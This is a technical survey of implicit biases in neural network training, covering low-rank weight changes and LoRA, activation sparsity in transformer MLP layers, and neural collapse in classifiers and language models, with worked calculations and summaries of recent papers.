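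Wang and colleagues explain why flatter spectra might be useful. If a weight matrix stores each fact as a link from one vector to another, and the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, then each fact has its own singular direction. Gradient descent strengthens common facts much faster than rare ones, which produces a steep spectrum, while Muon strengthens both at nearly the same rate. In a test with invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others, Muon learned the details of rarely mentioned people better than Adam did. On this account, a model can have a low effective rank because it has not yet learned the rarer facts, rather than because it has found a simpler solution.

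### Low-rank adaptation

Many researchers fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a low-rank change to it:

$$W=W_0+\tilde\alpha\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\tilde\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r=8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4 percent as many.

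LoRA often works well, which shows that a good low-rank change to the weights exists in those cases, but not that full fine-tuning finds one. Full fine-tuning can arrive at any change that fits the data, and in matrix factorization, gradient descent sometimes misses a low-rank solution that exists.

Qu and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B, using Adam and $r=8$:

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
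|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| Writing code | 35.6% | 27.9% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 67.5% | 67.4% |

Restricting the rank lowers the score on code by almost eight points. It does not lower the score on commonsense reasoning, but that may be because the pretrained model needed little change of any kind for that task.

LoRA can do better than full fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to the ideal rank. When Qu and colleagues used Adam to fine-tune a model they had pretrained with Muon, LoRA gave a slightly lower perplexity than full fine-tuning. They argue that switching optimizers disrupts what the model has learned, and that LoRA reduces the damage by limiting how far the weights can move.

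To know the rank of the changes from full fine-tuning, one would have to measure them directly. For training from scratch, Boix-Adserà and colleagues found changes of low stable rank, but a matrix can have low stable rank and still have many small but nonzero singular values, as matrix A does. Andriianov and colleagues provide indirect evidence about fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on partly wrong labels and penalized the nuclear norm of the change from the pretrained weights. Accuracy was up to 4.6 points higher than with an L2 penalty on the same change. If full fine-tuning with an L2 penalty already produced changes of very low rank, the nuclear-norm penalty should have improved accuracy less.

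### Sparse changes of high rank

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on rewards for its own outputs instead of on example texts. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that it changes only about 5 to 30 percent of a model's stored weights and leaves the rest exactly as they were. The changed weights are spread across nearly all the matrices, and the change to each matrix has almost full rank. A sparse matrix can have full rank, as the identity matrix does. This result is the opposite of the assumption behind LoRA, which is that the change to each matrix has low rank.

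Part of the sparsity may come from numerical precision. Models often store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Adam moves a weight by roughly $10^{-6}$ per step. Even if the optimizer keeps a more precise copy, the weight needs about 60 steps in the same direction to change its bfloat16 value, or about six with a learning rate ten times larger. Many weights that look unchanged may therefore have moved slightly.

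Mukherjee and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that reinforcement learning mostly trains on outputs the model already gives a high probability, so the weights don't need to change much. The two explanations are compatible, because rounding hides small changes.

Rounding can also raise the rank. Suppose the true change is the rank-1 matrix on the left, and rounding removes every entry below 3:

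$$\begin{pmatrix}9&6&3\\6&4&2\\3&2&1\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}9&6&3\\6&4&0\\3&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the right has rank 3, although its stable rank is 1.03. A nearly full exact rank therefore doesn't show that training itself used many directions equally. Testing that would require the effective or stable rank of the weight change, computed from weights stored at higher precision.

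### Activations

Activations are closer to what interpretability researchers study. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that the effective rank of MLP activations in Gemma and Llama models, divided by the number of dimensions, consistently fell as the models got larger. So activations in larger models seem to occupy a smaller fraction of the available directions, though not necessarily fewer directions in total.

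The method may exaggerate the trend. Szatkowski and colleagues compute the effective rank for one batch of text at a time, and it can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch. The MLP layers of the smallest Gemma model have 6,912 neurons, and those of the largest have 21,504. With a batch of 2,000 tokens, the effective rank could be at most 29 percent of the number of neurons in the smallest model's layers and 9 percent in the largest's, whatever the models had learned. Larger batches would weaken this effect. The models also differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't identify a cause.

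Activations can also be low-rank without being sparse. In these gated layers, the gate's output and the final neuron activations had similar effective rank, but accuracy dropped at a lower level of sparsity in the gate's output.

The stable rank of activations can be low even without training. According to *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025), the activations in intermediate layers have a stable rank below a small constant that doesn't depend on the width. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every entry of a large activation matrix is the ReLU of an independent standard Gaussian number. The entries have a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and a mean square of $\tfrac12$. Because the mean is positive, all the rows share one strong direction, whose squared singular value is about $1/(2\pi)$ times the number of entries. The stable rank is then about

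$$\frac{1/2}{1/(2\pi)}=\pi\approx3.1,$$

whatever the size of the matrix. The remaining directions are as random as before, so the activations still vary in all of them.

Trained transformers also have a long tail of weaker directions. Liu, Paquette and Sous report in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that the activation spectrum falls as a power law with an exponent below 1. The exponent increases in later layers and with fine-tuning, so the spectrum becomes steeper. But if the values fall as $k^{-0.5}$ over 1,000 directions, for example, the 100 strongest account for only 30 percent of the sum.

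Depth can cause low-rank activations even without gradient descent. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) computed the effective rank (without the exponential) of a matrix of similarities between the last-layer activations for different inputs. Among networks with random weights, deeper ones had a lower effective rank. This is roughly because differences between directions multiply across layers. If every layer stretches one direction 20 percent more than another, the ratio between them is about 18 after 16 layers.

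After training, deeper networks still had lower-rank activations, even when networks of every depth fitted the data perfectly. Huh and colleagues found the same bias in linear networks trained with several other methods, including an evolutionary algorithm and random search. They attribute the bias to the larger share of possible parameter settings that give low-rank activations in deep networks, which makes almost any search method likely to find one. The bias can also make training harder. When the target was a high-rank linear function, their deepest ReLU networks had trouble fitting even the training data, while shallow ones fitted it perfectly.

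## Sparse activations in transformer MLP layers

After training, most MLP neurons in a transformer with ReLU activations output zero on any given token, even without a sparsity penalty. Different tokens activate different neurons, so this bias is closer to what interpretability researchers look for than a bias toward low-rank weights is.

An MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i ,$$

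where neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$ and output weights $v_i$. With random weights, $k_i\cdot x$ is positive about half the time, so about half of the neurons fire.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) tracked the share of active neurons during the training of T5-Base, a language model with 24 layers of 3,072 neurons each. By the end of training, the average had fallen from 50 percent to 2.7 percent, or about 83 neurons per layer. The share ranged from 1.1 percent in the sparsest layer to 12.0 percent in the densest. These figures were nearly the same on new text as on the training text. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier, the average was 6.3 percent.

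Li and colleagues recorded the first layer of a trained T5 on 409,600 tokens. About 93.5 percent of the neurons fired on fewer than one token in ten, but every neuron fired at least occasionally. The layer's low average firing rate therefore did not come from a few neurons always firing while the rest never did.

Larger models had a smaller share of active neurons. In a 32-layer T5, less than 1 percent of neurons were active in many of the middle layers. Wider layers also had a smaller share of active neurons, but a larger number of them. Some other architectures were less sparse. In convolutional networks, more than 10 percent of activations were nonzero in every layer, and in some layers of MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, more than 50 percent were.

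Li and colleagues also tested how much further the sparsity could go. They trained a ViT on a smaller image dataset with an explicit L1 penalty on the activations:

| Strength of the penalty | Active neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 73.2% |

Ordinary training doesn't minimize the number of active neurons, since a penalty of 0.1 reduced it by about 40 percent while accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

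### Training on random data

One possible explanation is that images and text have a simple structure, which the network captures with a few neurons at a time. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the structure by training ViT models on images with random labels and on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in each layer were active.

These networks could still have memorized their training examples. In a third experiment, every image and label was random and the network never saw the same pair twice, so there was nothing to learn or memorize. The first four layers became even sparser than with real data, while some middle layers had 10 to 20 percent of their neurons active. Activations therefore become much sparser than at initialization even when the data has no structure, although structure does affect how sparse they are.

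When the labels are pure noise, the best prediction is the same for every image. A neuron that responds to some images and not others only adds error, so silencing neurons lowers the loss. In two-layer networks trained on fresh random data, Li and colleagues found that the share of active neurons fell almost to zero. Sparse activations can therefore arise even when the data has no meaningful features for the network to represent.

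### Current language models

Most recent language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which rarely output exactly zero, so counting zeros is a poor measure of their sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues instead measured how many activations they could set to zero with little loss of performance. For each activation vector, they kept just enough of the largest entries to make up a fraction $p$ of its L1 norm and set the rest to zero. For example, with activations of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $p=0.9$, the rule keeps the first two and removes the other 60 percent of the entries. They define critical sparsity as the highest share of entries they can remove while the model retains at least 99 percent of its original performance.

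The table gives this value for the neuron activations in three families of pretrained models, averaged over nine tasks.

| Family | Critical sparsity, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 50% (1B), 59% (4B), 69% (12B), 74% (27B) |
| Llama 3 | 44% (1B), 50% (3B), 52% (8B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 47% (0.5B), 50% (1.5B), 71% (3B), 61% (7B), 72% (14B), 66% (32B) |

Critical sparsity tends to rise with model size, though not steadily in the Qwen models, whose width and depth don't grow in proportion. As with T5, larger models need a smaller fraction of their neurons, but not a smaller number. The smallest Gemma model needs about 3,400 of the 6,912 neurons in each layer, and the largest needs about 5,600 of 21,504.

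The lower values in the table are weak evidence of sparsity. A vector of independent Gaussian numbers has no sparse structure, yet removing the half of its entries smallest in magnitude takes away only 7 percent of its squared length. The largest Gemma model's 74 percent is harder to explain this way, because removing that share of the Gaussian entries would take away 26 percent. These models also have gated layers, where an activation is small if either of its two factors is. In the largest Gemma model, the gate's output alone has a critical sparsity of only 53 percent.

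Critical sparsity also depends on the task and on later training. For the largest Gemma model, it was 74 percent before instruction tuning and 84 percent after, with the same architecture.

Some recent models again produce activations that are exactly zero, because they use squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and sets the rest to zero. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 162-million-parameter transformer with this activation function, and the share of zeros quickly rose from about 50 to 82 percent. In Nemotron-H-8B, a much larger pretrained model, they measured 92.7 percent. This share varied little between texts, and the lowest average in any of 256 batches was 91.8 percent.

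The training setup can matter as much as the activation function. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a T5-Base with ReLU for as many steps as Li and colleagues had, but on only part of the same text collection. About 30 percent of its neurons stayed active, more than ten times the earlier figure.

### The first training step

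Li and colleagues explain the start of the decline with a short calculation. Suppose the MLP layer is the last one in the network, its target is $y$, and the loss is half the squared error. Write $p_i$ for neuron $i$'s pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU. If the neuron is active, the slope of the loss with respect to $p_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}=p_i\|v_i\|^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(p_j)\,v_j\cdot v_i-v_i\cdot y .$$

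At initialization, the output weights are random, have mean zero, and are unrelated to each other and to the target. The last two terms then average to zero, while the first is always positive. Gradient descent therefore lowers the pre-activation of every active neuron on average. Before training, a neuron's output is unrelated to the target, so on average it only adds error. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the cross-entropy loss.

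The proof covers only the last hidden layer. It also stops applying after the first step, because the output weights then depend on the target. The average push is proportional to $p_i$, so it weakens as the activation shrinks. By itself it would produce small activations rather than zeros, and something else would have to push the pre-activations below zero.

Measurements suggest that this happens. In BERT models, Li and colleagues found that the average pre-activation started at zero and soon became negative. If pre-activations were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a mean of $-1.9$ would leave about 2.7 percent of neurons active. In T5, the share of active neurons also fell mostly early in training and then stayed fairly stable, so an explanation that applies only to early training could still account for much of the sparsity.

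*Bug or Feature²* (2026) attributes activation sparsity directly to a negative drift of the weights. The paper extends the gradient result to every intermediate layer and allows the output weights of different neurons to be positively correlated. The drift depends on the activation function, the normalization layer and the loss, which may help explain why similar architectures differ in sparsity.

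### Large steps and other sources of noise

Other explanations cover the whole of training but apply to simpler networks or unusual training methods. They are easiest to follow in a two-layer network with output $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)$. The squared length of its gradient with respect to all the weights is

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2=\sum_{j\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big[(w_j\cdot x)^2+a_j^2\,\|x\|^2\Big].$$

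An inactive neuron contributes nothing to this sum, so a training method that favors small gradients of the output can reduce them by making neurons inactive.

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argue that SGD learns sparse features when its steps are large. Such steps can prevent the loss from settling. For example, suppose gradient descent minimizes $\tfrac14(1-\theta^2)^2$. The curvature at the solution $\theta=1$ is 2, so a step size above 1 is too large to converge there. With a step size of 1.1, $\theta$ ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12.

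While the loss plateaus above zero, the noise in SGD persists. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that a step on one random example is equivalent to a step on the full dataset with random errors added to the labels, and the average squared size of these errors is proportional to the loss. In diagonal networks, persistent noise shrinks the coefficients that aren't needed to fit the data. They conjecture that in other networks the noise shrinks the gradients of the output in the same way. In a two-layer ReLU network, each neuron would then fire on as few training examples as possible while the network still fits the data.

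They support the conjecture with experiments on networks of increasing complexity, in which a longer phase of large steps led to sparser features. Their measure counts distinct active features, so a group of duplicate neurons counts once. A condensed layer could therefore be sparse by this measure even if all its neurons fired. In one example, the test error of a convolutional network trained with weight decay ranged from 12 to 35 percent, depending on the step size and when it was reduced.

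Li and colleagues also found that higher learning rates gave sparser activations in two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. But they trained their transformers with Adam or similar optimizers, and the argument about SGD noise would need changes to apply to those.

Sharpness-aware training penalizes large gradients more directly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then updates the original weights using the gradient at the new point. To a first approximation, this adds $\rho\,\|\nabla L\|$ to the loss. For a single example with half the squared error as its loss, $\|\nabla L\|$ is the size of the error times $\|\nabla f\|$, so the formula above applies again. According to Peng and colleagues, Andriushchenko and others showed in 2023 that in two-layer networks, sharpness-aware training adds a component to the gradient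 that lowers pre-activations.

Noise in the inputs can have a similar effect. Peng and colleagues cite work by Bricken and others, who made activations sparser by adding Gaussian noise to the training examples. Small changes in the input alter the output of an active neuron but not that of a neuron whose pre-activation is well below zero.

Standard training includes neither sharpness-aware steps nor added Gaussian noise. These experiments therefore show that such pressures can produce sparsity, but not that they cause it in ordinary transformers.

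### Sparsity as a ratio

Peng and colleagues wanted an explanation of sparse activations that holds for deep networks at any point in training. They derived an exact equation that relates the number of active neurons to the flatness of the loss, or how little it curves as the weights change. Researchers often suggest that SGD favors flat solutions because its noise drives it out of sharp ones.

The simplest version concerns a network that processes one token at a time. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one example and $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ in some MLP layer with input $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's input weights is $(\partial\ell/\partial a_i)\,x$ if the neuron fires and zero if it doesn't. The squared length of the gradient for all the layer's input weights $K$ is therefore

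$$\|\nabla_K\ell\|^2=\|x\|^2\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\left(\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial a_i}\right)^2 .$$

Averaged over the training set, this equals the average number of active neurons times the average contribution of an active neuron. Dividing by that contribution gives

$$\text{average number of active neurons}=\frac{F}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x\|^2\left(\dfrac{\partial\ell}{\partial a_i}\right)^2\ \middle|\ a_i>0\right]},\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_K\ell\|^2 .$$

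The numerator $F$ is what connects the equation to flatness. With the cross-entropy loss, $\ell=-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Differentiating twice shows that

$$\|\nabla_K\ell\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\nabla_K^2\ell+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\nabla_K^2q}{q}.$$

The first term on the right is the sum of the loss's second derivatives, a standard measure of flatness that is lower for flatter solutions. The second term measures the curvature of the probability $q$ in the same way. Peng and colleagues call the average of the two terms together "augmented flatness".

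In the denominator, $\|x\|^2$ is the squared norm of the layer's input. LayerNorm without learned scale factors fixes it at the number of input dimensions. The other factor, $(\partial\ell/\partial a_i)^2$, measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in an active neuron's output.

Suppose half the neurons in a layer of 3,072 are active at the start of training. If $F$ grows tenfold during training and the denominator grows a hundredfold, the number of active neurons falls from 1,536 to about 154, or 5 percent of the layer. Peng and colleagues observed that both quantities grew in image transformers, especially early in training, but the denominator grew faster.

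In the equation, a total equals a count times an average. This holds for any network, trained or not, and for any training algorithm, so it doesn't show that flatness causes sparsity. If one of the quantities changes, at least one other must change too, but the equation can't be used to tell which changed first or why.

$F$ increased as the activations became sparser, so by this measure the loss became less flat. This also doesn't fit the simplest account, in which training makes the loss flatter and the activations become sparse as a result. Training could also lower $F$ without silencing any neurons, by making the loss less sensitive to the active ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they can't yet explain theoretically why the quantities change as they do. They conjecture that ordinary training has already used up most of the other ways to reduce $F$, which would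 leave sparsity as the main one.

The equation needs adjusting for transformers because they use the same MLP weights for every token, so gradients from different tokens can partly cancel. Peng and colleagues apply it to an imaginary copy of the network in which each token has its own MLP weights. $F$ then describes the flatness of this copy rather than of the model itself, though they relate it to how well the model withstands noise in its hidden activations.

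Experiments that change a term of the ratio are better evidence about causes. Peng and colleagues kept the LayerNorm scale factors from falling below 1, added separate biases for each token to increase gradient noise, and replaced ReLU with a function whose slope increases for positive inputs. Together, these changes reduced the share of active neurons on test images from 8.7 to 5.5 percent in a ViT, while accuracy fell from 77.4 to 76.8 percent. In T5, the share fell from 30 to 18 percent. The reduction in the ViT was much smaller without the lower limit on the scale factors, although that run also differed in other settings. In T5, the limit made little difference to the scale factors, so the reduction must have come from the other two changes.

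Peng and colleagues also tested whether training favors zero outputs or zero slopes, which can't be distinguished with ReLU because an inactive neuron has both. They designed activation functions with a flat section where the output is 1.6 or $-1.6$ instead of zero. In most layers of a ViT trained with these functions and the added biases, at least 70 percent of the neurons ended up on the flat section, where their outputs were far from zero but small changes in the input no longer affected them. This counts against explanations based only on shrinking activations, such as the argument about the first training step. In these networks, training made most neurons unresponsive on a given input, which produces zeros only if the activation function is flat at zero.

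### Rarely active neurons and features

In a ReLU transformer, the output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of a few vectors from a larger set, as in a sparse dictionary. Each layer of T5-Base has 3,072 output vectors $v_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, and on a typical token it combines about 83 of them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes the resemblance exact by keeping only the $K$ largest activations in each MLP layer, as some sparse autoencoders do. Across 35 small models, the loss was higher when fewer neurons were active and lower when the layers were wider. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes language models deliberately made sparser than T5, averaging fewer than 30 active neurons per layer.

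However, researchers often apply sparse autoencoders to the residual stream, which sums the outputs of many layers. After T5-Base's 12 encoder layers, about 1,000 neuron output vectors have been added to each token's residual stream, more than the stream has dimensions. The residual stream is therefore not sparse in terms of these vectors, even though each layer's contribution is.

A rarely active neuron can also respond to several unrelated features. If five features each appear on 0.5 percent of tokens, and never on the same token, a neuron that responds to all five fires on only 2.5 percent of tokens, about the average for T5. This kind of overlap in what a neuron responds to can arise by chance at initialization, as described earlier. A neuron that responds to a single feature found on 2.5 percent of tokens fires just as often, so firing rate alone can't distinguish the two.

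Which neurons fire together may be more informative. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) found that sparse mixtures of experts can approximate the dense MLP layers of pretrained language models well. A mixture of experts divides its neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The approximation failed when the layers received Gaussian noise instead of the model's real activations, so it depends on structure in those activations. By contrast, the sparsity that Li and colleagues measured appeared even in networks trained on random data. However, a group of neurons that the model uses together is not necessarily a single feature.

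The number of zeros also depends heavily on the activation function. Li and colleagues found no sparsity in a BERT model with tanh, which is flat only near outputs of 1 and $-1$, though that model was also less accurate. According to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), researchers can switch language models from smooth activation functions back to ReLU with little loss of performance, and some variants have more than 90 percent zeros in parts of their MLP layers. One model can therefore have almost no zeros while another with similar abilities has mostly zeros. If both represent much the same features, the share of zeros can't measure how sparse those features are.

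## Neural collapse: class representations with few dimensions

When researchers train an image classifier long after it has learned to classify every training image correctly, its last-layer representations become simple in a way that has little to do with how many neurons are active. All the images of a class end up at nearly the same point, and the points for the different classes form a symmetric pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found this in three kinds of network on seven standard image datasets and named it neural collapse. It has four parts:

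1. The representations of all training images in a class converge to their mean.
2. After subtracting the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and form equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the centered means form an equilateral triangle in a plane, for example with corners at $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$. The weight vectors point to the same corners, so an image at the first corner gets scores of $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Four classes form a tetrahedron in three dimensions, and $K$ classes form a simplex in $K-1$ dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would therefore use only 9 of its 512 last-layer dimensions.

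When $K$ class means form a simplex, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is $-1/(K-1)$. An average cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ is only weak evidence of collapse, because any $K$ centered vectors of equal length have that average, as Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. For example, four class means at $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have an average cosine of $-\tfrac13$, although the classes form two pairs that each share a mean. Evidence of collapse therefore also requires checking that the individual angles are equal, as Papyan and colleagues did.

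### Why the symmetric arrangement is optimal

Most theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. It assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to produce any last-layer representation, so it drops them and treats each example's representation $h_i$ as a free parameter. With weight decay, the problem becomes

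$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(Wh_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2 ,$$

where $W$ holds the final weights, the columns of $H$ are the representations, and $\ell$ is the loss for label $y_i$.

Each class collapses to a point because replacing its representations with their mean reduces the sum of the average loss and the penalty, unless they were already equal. The average loss can't rise, because $\ell$ is convex in $h_i$, and the penalty falls if the representations differ.

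The arrangement of the points follows from symmetry. Let $Z$ be the $K\times K$ matrix of scores that the $K$ class means receive. Penalizing the squares of two factors amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product, so the problem is to minimize the loss plus a multiple of the nuclear norm of $Z$. Both terms are convex, and if every class has the same number of examples, neither changes when we renumber the classes. Averaging $Z$ over all possible renumberings therefore can't make it worse. The averaged matrix has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Cross-entropy depends only on the gap $a$ between those values, and for a given gap the nuclear norm is smallest when each column sums to zero:

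$$Z=a\left(I-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right).$$

The factorization of this matrix with the smallest penalty puts the class means at the corners of a simplex and points the weight vectors at them. For squared loss without bias terms, the target is the identity matrix, and the penalty shrinks all its singular values equally. The class means are then perpendicular and span $K$ dimensions instead of $K-1$.

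*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) proves that for cross-entropy the simplex is the only optimum if there are at least as many dimensions as classes. If there are more dimensions than classes, every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle that training can escape. The paper's ResNet-18 models collapsed under three quite different optimizers, SGD, Adam and L-BFGS (which also uses estimates of curvature).

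In this model, the loss and the explicit penalty are therefore enough to explain collapse, regardless of the optimizer's implicit bias. Papyan and colleagues also used weight decay, but a related implicit bias exists without it. According to *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024), Ji and others showed that gradient flow on the same model without a penalty converges in direction to a stationary point of its max-margin problem.

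The argument doesn't use the inputs, so the model predicts collapse even for random labels. Zhu and colleagues observed collapse in networks trained on random labels, so collapse, like sparse activations, can occur when there is nothing meaningful to learn.

### Collapse in earlier layers

According to *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024), Rangamani and others found that the points within a class also converge in intermediate layers. In full deep neural collapse, the class means in those layers would be symmetric too. To see whether full collapse is optimal, Súkeník and colleagues extended the unconstrained features model to several ReLU layers, with squared loss and weight decay on every layer.

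A penalty on the squared weights of many layers favors low rank more strongly than the nuclear norm does. Deep neural collapse has rank $K$ in every layer, but Súkeník and colleagues constructed a solution whose rank is only about $\sqrt{2K}$. For ten classes, the intermediate layers of this solution have five types of neuron, and each class activates a different one of the ten possible pairs of types. Every neuron therefore responds to four classes, and the class means span five dimensions.

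The last hidden layer has to separate the ten classes again. It has one type of neuron for each pair, with weights of $-1$ on the two types in that pair and $+1$ on the other three. The input to such a neuron is proportional to $-2$ for its own class, 0 for a class that shares one member with it and 2 for a class that shares none. These inputs form a matrix of rank 5, but the ReLU removes the negative values, which raises the rank to 10.

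The low-rank solution has a lower loss than deep collapse if the model has at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes. In experiments, some solutions also had a lower loss than deep collapse with somewhat fewer classes. With two layers or two classes, deep collapse is optimal. For any number of layers, every optimal solution has one point per class in the last hidden layer, so the low-rank bias changes how these points are arranged but doesn't spread out examples of the same class.

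Gradient descent also finds low-rank solutions in practice. Súkeník and colleagues attached five fully connected layers to a small ResNet and trained the whole network with strong weight decay. On CIFAR-10 the third added layer had rank 8 or 9, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it had rank 5 to 7. Some MNIST runs reached the solution built from pairs.

With weak weight decay or very wide layers, however, gradient descent on the simplified model often reaches deep collapse, even though lower-rank solutions have lower loss. In this case, the implicit bias of training works against low rank. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, prove that deep collapse is not generally optimal for cross-entropy either. They argue that deep collapse appears so often because it is more common in the loss landscape than other solutions where the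 gradient vanishes.

The solution built from pairs looks a little like a sparse dictionary, since each class combines two of five shared components. But the model contains no inputs, so which classes share a component is arbitrary. There are also fewer components than classes, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has more elements than the layer has dimensions.

### Proofs for whole networks

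The unconstrained features model leaves open whether a real network can produce the representations it assumes. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent collapses each class's representations to a point in certain complete networks. The network must end in at least two linear layers, and its first layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10). No layer after the second can be wider than the one before it. The proof also requires smooth activations, squared loss with a small amount of weight decay, suitable initial weights, small steps and long training.

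Training fits the labels first. Weight decay then balances the linear layers, so that $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$ and $W_lW_l^\top$ become nearly equal. After that, the second-to-last layer can produce only directions that affect the last layer's output, so any difference between the representations of two images in a class would change the output. Since the outputs for a class are already almost the same, the representations must be almost the same too.

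Jacot and colleagues' proof that the class means are also symmetric requires the largest and smallest nonzero singular values of the last layer to be nearly equal. In a stack of L balanced linear layers, the ratio between these values in each layer is the Lth root of the ratio for the product of the layers. If the product's ratio is 100, each layer's ratio is 10 with two layers and about 2.2 with six. The means therefore become more symmetric as the number of linear layers grows, provided the product's ratio stays bounded. Jacot and colleagues prove such a bound near a global optimum and for certain solutions that are stable at large learning rates. In their experiments, adding linear layers made the class means more symmetric but had little effect on the variation within classes.

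Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) study architectures closer to current ones in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that the best solutions of such networks approach neural collapse as depth increases, because the weight-decay penalty for moving representations shrinks. If $L$ blocks move a point by a total distance $D$ in equal steps, each moves it by $D/L$. With one weight matrix per block, the total of the squared weights is then roughly $D^2/L$, which vanishes for large $L$. With the usual two matrices per MLP block, the total stays near $2D$, so the theorem requires weight decay to vanish as depth grows. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches the optimum, and it assumes that all classes are equally common and that identical contexts always have the same label.

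### Variation that survives collapse

Small differences within a class can be informative even in a network that appears fully collapsed. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the usual measures, the representations collapsed into five groups. They then split each group into two clusters without using the original labels, and the clusters closely matched the original classes. A linear classifier trained on the clusters identified the ten original classes in test images with more than 93 percent accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The structure within the groups was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

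This is a problem for methods that find features by how much variance they explain. If the differences within classes make up 1 percent of the variance, a sparse autoencoder that reproduces only the class means explains the other 99 percent. Learning directions for airplanes and dogs would improve its reconstruction very little, although a linear classifier can separate them.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found several settings in which networks that collapsed more on the training set did worse on test data and on new tasks. This makes sense for new tasks, which may depend on distinctions that the original labels ignore. Evidence is mixed on whether test images also collapse. According to Yang and colleagues, Hui and colleagues concluded that they don't, while Galanti and others found that collapse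 extends to test images and even to new classes.

### Why language models are different

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token that could come next. But *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four usual conditions for neural collapse that language models violate. There are far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, the same context can have several continuations, and training stops long before the loss reaches zero. Wu and Papyan's models had 29,233 tokens, too many to form a simplex in the 1,024 dimensions of even the widest models. More than half of the sequences in their training data began with "Once upon a time", and a comma followed in only three quarters of those.

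The ambiguity alone rules out full collapse in a model that predicts well. If two contexts have the same last-layer representation, the model makes the same prediction for both. A model that predicts well could therefore map all contexts that precede a comma to a single point only if every possible next token were equally likely after each of those contexts as after the others.

Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters and found that they moved partway toward collapse. In larger models and with more training, the variation within classes fell relative to the distance between classes, and the class means spread out more evenly, but the output weights did not align with the class means.

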